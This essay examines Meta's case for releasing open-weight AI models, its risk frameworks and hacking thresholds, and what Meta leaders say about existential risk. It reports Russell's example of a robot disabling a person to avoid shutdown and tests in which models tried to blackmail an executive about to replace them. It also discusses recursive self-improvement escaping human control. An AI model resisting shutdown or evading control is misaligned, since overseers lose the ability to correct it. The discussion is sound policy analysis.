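Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst should name a specific threat, assess how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope, and then look for evidence of how much risk open models add. The analyst should also ask how easily society could defend against the added risk and state any assumptions.

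When they applied this method to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not made the full comparison. In their own worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can run the same searches, but found that open image generators had made it easier to create fake sexual images of real people. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, also organised its 2024 report on open weights around marginal risks and benefits. It advised the government to monitor the risks and not to restrict open weights for the time being.

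These findings support Meta's decision to release the Llama models of that period. They can't settle whether releasing later models is justified, because the marginal risk depends on what the model can do. A finding that a 2023 model added little to a web search is almost no evidence about the risk from a 2026 model that can work on its own for hours.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose five companies in turn each release a model that makes some crime 5% easier than the best model already available. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have made the crime about 28% easier (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28).

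Meta has changed its rules on this point. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) counted existing AI models among the resources that criminals already had. The 2026 version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, instead compares what people could do with a model to what they could do without general-purpose AI. This test is stricter because one release can no longer be used to justify the next.

### Meta's thresholds for release

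Both frameworks sort models by how much they could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. The first covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The second, from April 2026, added loss of human control over AI. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the second framework applies to both open and closed models.

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
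|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Release | Release |
| High | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Release only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Stop development until adequate safeguards exist | Develop further only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels; release only as for high risk |

The 2026 wording differs little from the earlier version at the "high" level, though it sounds more permissive, because the earlier version also allowed a release once Meta had reduced the risk. It is harder to know whether safeguards on an open model can reliably reduce that risk, which Meta seems to recognise. Before publishing weights, it commits to testing the model against skilled opponents who can retrain it, and to training the model in the dangerous subject to see how capable it could become. If Meta does this well, it is the right test, because it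 measures what people could do with the model after release and not just how the model behaves as released.

In October, Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds for release under what it now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It published detailed results with the model and promised a full evaluation report "soon". A late report is a minor fault when a model is closed, but the release of an open model can't be reversed, so outsiders see the full evidence too late to change the decision.

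### A model that can break into computers

Zuckerberg gives the example in the essay of one person with a superintelligent hacker, who could break into almost any system. He argues that all systems would become more secure if everyone had such a hacker, because people would use it to find and repair the systems' weaknesses.

This could well be right in the long run. A repaired flaw is gone for good, and Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make it possible to verify that most of the world's code is secure. He also mentions that companies, including Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, had recently used open models to patch vulnerabilities during security incidents. The difficulty is the period before the repairs are finished.

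Take an invented company with 200 flaws in its software. Its defenders have plenty of computing power and fix 95% of them, which leaves ten. An attacker with far less power has a 10% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

If the defenders fix 99% of the flaws, two remain and the attacker's chance falls to 19%. Greater resources help, as Zuckerberg says, but only if defenders use them to fix nearly every flaw before attackers start looking. A small firm that installs its updates late gets little benefit from them.

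His other claims don't justify releasing the weights in this case either. Scrutiny might reveal that the model is dangerous, but Meta couldn't take it back. The marginal risk would be large by assumption, since a model that can break into almost anything would help attackers far more than a web search does. The argument about power is the strongest of the four here, because a hacking tool controlled by only one company or government would be frightening. But it supports giving many defenders access, which Meta could do from its own servers.

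In the near term, Zuckerberg wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can secure critical systems early. That is sensible, but in proposing it he also admits that releasing such a model to everyone at once could be dangerous.

Meta's April framework is stricter still. Meta first tests a model on simple hacking puzzles. If the model's chance of solving them within ten attempts reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats the model as high-risk until Meta has run more realistic tests. This is a low threshold, since a model that succeeds on 13% of single attempts would reach it. The rating becomes firm if, for example, the model can break into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

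A superintelligent hacker would easily pass that test. Under the framework, Meta could then release it only with safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate. Several of the safeguards the framework lists, such as identity checks, limits on use and monitoring for abuse, work only while Meta runs the model. So Meta's own rules would probably forbid it to publish the weights of the model that Zuckerberg uses to argue for giving everyone access.

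### Who decides

Under the April framework, either Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, or its director of alignment and risk decides whether to release a model. The board of directors has a general duty to oversee compliance. In August, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence, and that Meta was giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them.

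This would be a real improvement on leaving the matter to executives who also want to launch products, but it has limits. The promise covers approving the criteria and reviewing each release, which may or may not include the power to stop one. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board. Meta did not mention the board when it announced Muse Spark Open two months later.

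## What Meta's leaders have said about existential risk

People at Meta have made four different claims about existential risk: superhuman AI is a long way off, it would not seek power, engineers can build it to stay under control, and the greater danger is a few people controlling it. Speakers often treat these claims as one, but someone could believe, for example, that superhuman AI is close and still expect it to be easy to control.

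| | Is superhuman AI far off? | Would it seek power? | Can people keep control? | Is concentrated control the greater danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, 2019–2025 | Yes, if the field relies on language models | No | Yes, by design | Yes |
| Nick Clegg, July 2023 | Models of the time were far from it | – | – | – |
| Mark Zuckerberg, August 2026 | No, a few years at most | Possibly | Yes, if many AI systems check one another | Yes |
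| Alexandr Wang, November 2026 | No | – | Not if AI improves itself without constraints | – |

A dash means that the remarks described below don't address the question.

### LeCun on the limits of language models

LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". He has never called superhuman AI impossible, but he has said that language models won't achieve it. In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that text contains only a small part of what people know, because people learn most of it by living in the physical world. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He thought that language models had at most a primitive ability to understand the physical world, remember, reason and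 plan.

He also had a mathematical argument, which he presented in talks in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% and an answer of 500 tokens, that is less than 1%.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, disagreed about the timing. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio replied in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that nobody can be sure of the date, and that working out safety methods and laws could take many years. LeCun responded to warnings of this kind in a Financial Times interview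 in October 2023, saying the debate was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

This premise has not held up well. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Lichtenberg noted in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026) that the problem was 167 years old. One uncorrected mistake can ruin a long proof, so LeCun's formula implies that a language model should almost never produce a correct one. But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, while a model can check its work and try again.

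In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027, mainly because AI is already speeding up AI research. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

LeCun could fairly reply that a proof is text that people or computers can check, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that a machine can learn to clear a table. He may be right, but that would not make the risk remote, because AI that can't clear a table could still automate AI research or break into computers.

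### Would a machine want power?

LeCun has defended his second premise the longest. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because humans happen to have both. They said that evolution gave our ancestors a survival instinct and a desire for status, but AI did not evolve this way, so it would have no such drives unless somebody built them in.

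Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected in a public exchange on LeCun's Facebook page that October. He argued that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it is off. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and which could press a button to disable a person who might switch it off.

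To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance that the person will switch the robot off on its way to the kitchen.

- If the robot goes straight for the coffee, it succeeds 98% of the time.
- If it disables the person first, it succeeds every time.

A robot that cares only about coffee will disable the person, however small the risk of being switched off.

LeCun replied that this could happen only in a world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them such a goal with no safeguards. In the example, a designer could subtract half a point for harming anyone. Disabling the person would then be worth 0.5 instead of 1, so the robot would risk being stopped instead. But the penalty wouldn't prevent the robot from locking the person out of the kitchen, which harms nobody and also guarantees the coffee. Both men are right about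 the example. They disagree about whether designers can foresee every such loophole or notice it in time.

Hinton similarly argued that power is useful for almost any goal, and added that there are few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. LeCun told MIT Technology Review in May 2023 that he completely disagreed. He said the smartest people are not the most dominating, and cited politics and business as evidence. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence causes a wish to dominate, but it does little to address Russell's argument, in which the robot has no such wish.

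Language models also weaken the argument from evolution, because they learn from what humans have written. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes tests in which 16 models from several developers ran a fictional company's email system. Many of them tried to blackmail an executive who was about to replace them. The tests show that a model can act to protect itself without anyone having programmed it to, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other options.

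### Goals and guardrails

LeCun set out his alternative to language models in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His proposed system has a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and a cost module, which scores how bad each predicted result would be. The system plans by searching for the actions with the lowest total cost. For a predicted state of the world *s*, the cost is

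$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The *IC* terms are intrinsic costs, which the designers fix and the system can't change. The *TC* terms are costs that the system learns to predict from experience. The weights *u* and *v* let the system emphasize different costs for different tasks. In later talks LeCun called this approach "objective-driven AI" and described the safety rules as guardrails. The system could not choose to ignore them, because choosing any action would involve satisfying them.

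Russell had already criticised this kind of design in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that people will generally fail to write rules that stop a sufficiently intelligent machine from doing something it has a reason to do, much as governments fail to write tax laws without loopholes. He prefers machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to let people correct them.

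LeCun responds that engineers would find the loopholes and add new terms. He compared the problem to making jet engines safe. Nobody could have explained how to do that before the engine existed, and engineers then did it by steady improvement. The comparison holds if early failures are small and designers can still change the machine afterwards. Bengio doubts that designers could count on this. He wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knows how to make superhuman AI behave as its developers intend, while companies are racing to build it.

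A bigger problem is that LeCun's reassuring argument about guardrails applies to a machine that doesn't exist. In the same 2023 talks in which he predicted that language models would fail, he also said they were impossible to control. This didn't worry him because he thought they would never become very capable. If he was wrong about that, his argument gives no reason to think language models are safe, since by his own account they don't have guardrails.

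The danger LeCun took most seriously was concentrated control of AI. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in charge of the technology. That could well be a catastrophe, but it doesn't make an existential catastrophe caused by AI itself less likely.

### Clegg's remarks and LeCun's departure

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told BBC radio in July 2023, the day after Meta released Llama 2, that the hype had run somewhat ahead of the technology. He said that many of the existential warnings were about models that did not yet exist, and that the models Meta was releasing were far short of those: "in many ways, they're quite stupid".

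This was a fair description of Llama 2. Because it was only about the models of the time, it is much easier to defend than LeCun's prediction about what language models could ever do. But it stopped applying as the models improved, so nobody can use it to defend a release in 2026.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025. He said he left because he thought Meta and its rivals were heading for a dead end by concentrating on language models. He co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris, which works on world models and raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. His statements since leaving are not evidence of Meta's views. Meta, meanwhile, kept building language models and began to describe its goal as superintelligence.

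### Zuckerberg on "doom"

In July 2017, Zuckerberg called people who talked up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Eight years later, in Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, which hinted at fewer open releases, he accepted that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns".

The August 2026 essay on Meta's website has a section on existential risk. Zuckerberg is still surprised that so many AI developers' discussions are "filled with doom", and says he doesn't understand why people who expect AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it. But he no longer treats the danger as imaginary. He describes a future in which AI gains enough power to put humanity "in peril", and asks how people can prevent it.

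His answer is a balance of power between many people's AI systems, which is also his argument for open weights. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

Zuckerberg defines alignment as making each agent serve its user. He argues that people will adopt agents only if they trust them, so by the time billions of people use them, the labs will have solved alignment. This is the weakest step in the essay, because people can trust something that later fails, and an agent that behaves well while people can correct it may stop doing so once they can't. Use by billions of people would still be good evidence that the agents are useful and usually do as they are told.

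He is more careful about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He thinks a lab that gives it no computing power will fall behind, but that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same hardware and so become more powerful than everyone else combined. He proposes giving it some computing power and committing the "significant majority" to people's own goals. He also thinks the labs should coordinate and adjust if a system shows signs of harmful behaviour.

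The arithmetic of his own example is not encouraging. Let *f* be the share of computing power that goes to self-improving AI, and *m* the factor by which it uses that power better than everyone else's AI. Its share of all the effective intelligence is then

$$\frac{fm}{fm + (1-f)}$$

If *f* is 10% and *m* is 100, the lab's share of the intelligence is 10 / 10.9, or about 92%. People would direct 90% of the computers but only about 8% of the intelligence. For people to direct most of the intelligence, *f* would have to be below 1%. Their share is larger if the lab passes each gain on to their agents straight away, because *m* then stays close to 1. How fast the improvements spread therefore matters at least as much as how Meta divides its computers, but Zuckerberg makes a commitment only about how the computers are divided.

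Platformer pointed out that the essay's policy proposals, such as faster approval of data centres and fewer restrictions on training data, match Meta's commercial interests. This is a reason to examine the argument closely, but not to think it false.

### Wang's warning

Wang published "Superintelligence is Arriving" on X on 22 November 2026, in response to Alpöge's announcement about the Riemann hypothesis. Lichtenberg reported that Wang called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison.

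Wang argued that AI had become steadily more useful over the previous two years at coding, at hacking and as an agent, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). In his view, the proof showed that raw intelligence was no longer the main obstacle. The remaining obstacles were specialised knowledge, experiments and the practical work of connecting systems. He therefore concluded that models would be able to automate all of AI research and become "clearly superhuman" at improving themselves, while speeding up work in biology, weapons and economics.

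Wang then said he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and equally hard to imagine it with AI 1,000 times smarter and more capable than people in every field. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes both claims in full.

The step from mathematics to AI research is plausible but not certain. A computer can check a proof quickly, whereas testing an idea in AI research can take weeks on expensive hardware. Wang allows for this by counting experiments among the remaining obstacles, but they could still slow the process a good deal. The words "fully unconstrained" leave open whether people could control self-improvement that has constraints.

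He criticised "lazy thinking" in the industry that treated superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open question. In *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, Sunil (2026) quoted his view that a good outcome was possible but probably needed the whole industry to depart from its "default path".

The post had more than 8 million views within half a day, and it alarmed people on both sides of American politics. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, said elected officials should do everything they could to stop AI labs from handing control of humanity to machines. Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, asked how many more such warnings it would take. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

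Wang replied to Favreau the same day, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable." He said Meta was investing more in safety every day and pointed out that it had delayed its Muse model for months. He also cited Zuckerberg's call for all labs to use the vast majority of their computing power for people and customers. Wang did not endorse banning recursive self-improvement in this reply, and Zuckerberg wrote in his essay that he expects Meta to take part in it.

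### Do these positions fit together?

Zuckerberg and Wang agree up to a point. Both think superintelligence is close, want people to direct it, and would limit how much computing power goes to self-improvement. Wang's "unconstrained" and Zuckerberg's "significant majority" are compatible.

Zuckerberg plans to give everyone superintelligence and let the systems check one another. This is difficult to reconcile with Wang's view that people could hardly control AI 1,000 times more capable than they are. If Wang is right, having many such systems may not help, because they might keep one another in balance without people controlling any of them. Zuckerberg's plan could still work for less capable systems, but he doesn't say at what level of ability it would stop working.

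Zuckerberg and Wang also appear to differ on speed. Zuckerberg writes that delaying American models by even a month could add "significant risk" to the country's lead, and Sunil reported that Zuckerberg had rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a global slowdown. Wang cites a delay of months as proof that Meta is responsible. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can choose to wait while opposing rules that would make it wait, and Zuckerberg allows that extra time may sometimes make a release safer. But if the default path is as dangerous as Wang fears, one company's restraint won't change it much. Zuckerberg's question about why people rush to build what they fear is now a reasonable one to ask Wang, whose employer expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion this year, largely on AI infrastructure.

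Open weights make the problem worse because Zuckerberg's limit on self-improvement applies only to Meta's own computers. Anyone who has downloaded a model can use every machine they own to improve it, and Meta can't add constraints later. This matters little while open models are too weak to do AI research alone, or while the people who run them have few chips, but it would matter a great deal if Meta released a model of the kind Wang describes. His warning is therefore consistent with releasing Muse Spark Open, if that model is well below this level, but not with a general policy of releasing the weights of the strongest models.

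### What London researchers have said

Very few public statements on existential risk by researchers connected with FAIR London have turned up, and none by Sebastian Riedel, Edward Grefenstette or Roberta Raileanu that can be dated.

Tim Rocktäschel comes closest to addressing existential risk. In June 2024, when he worked at Google DeepMind, he and several colleagues published *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They argued that the ingredients were in place for AI that keeps making new discoveries, and described open-endedness research as increasingly important for safety. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the view that superhuman AI is a distant prospect, but they did not predict whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

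Jakob Foerster, a co-author of the Rainbow Teaming paper, helped write *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) as an Oxford academic. He and his colleagues considered existing and future models and concluded that the benefits of openness outweighed the risks overall, which was close to Meta's position at the time.

Two papers are too few to establish a shared view at the London lab, and both men wrote them under other institutions' names. The others' silence doesn't show whether they agreed with LeCun.
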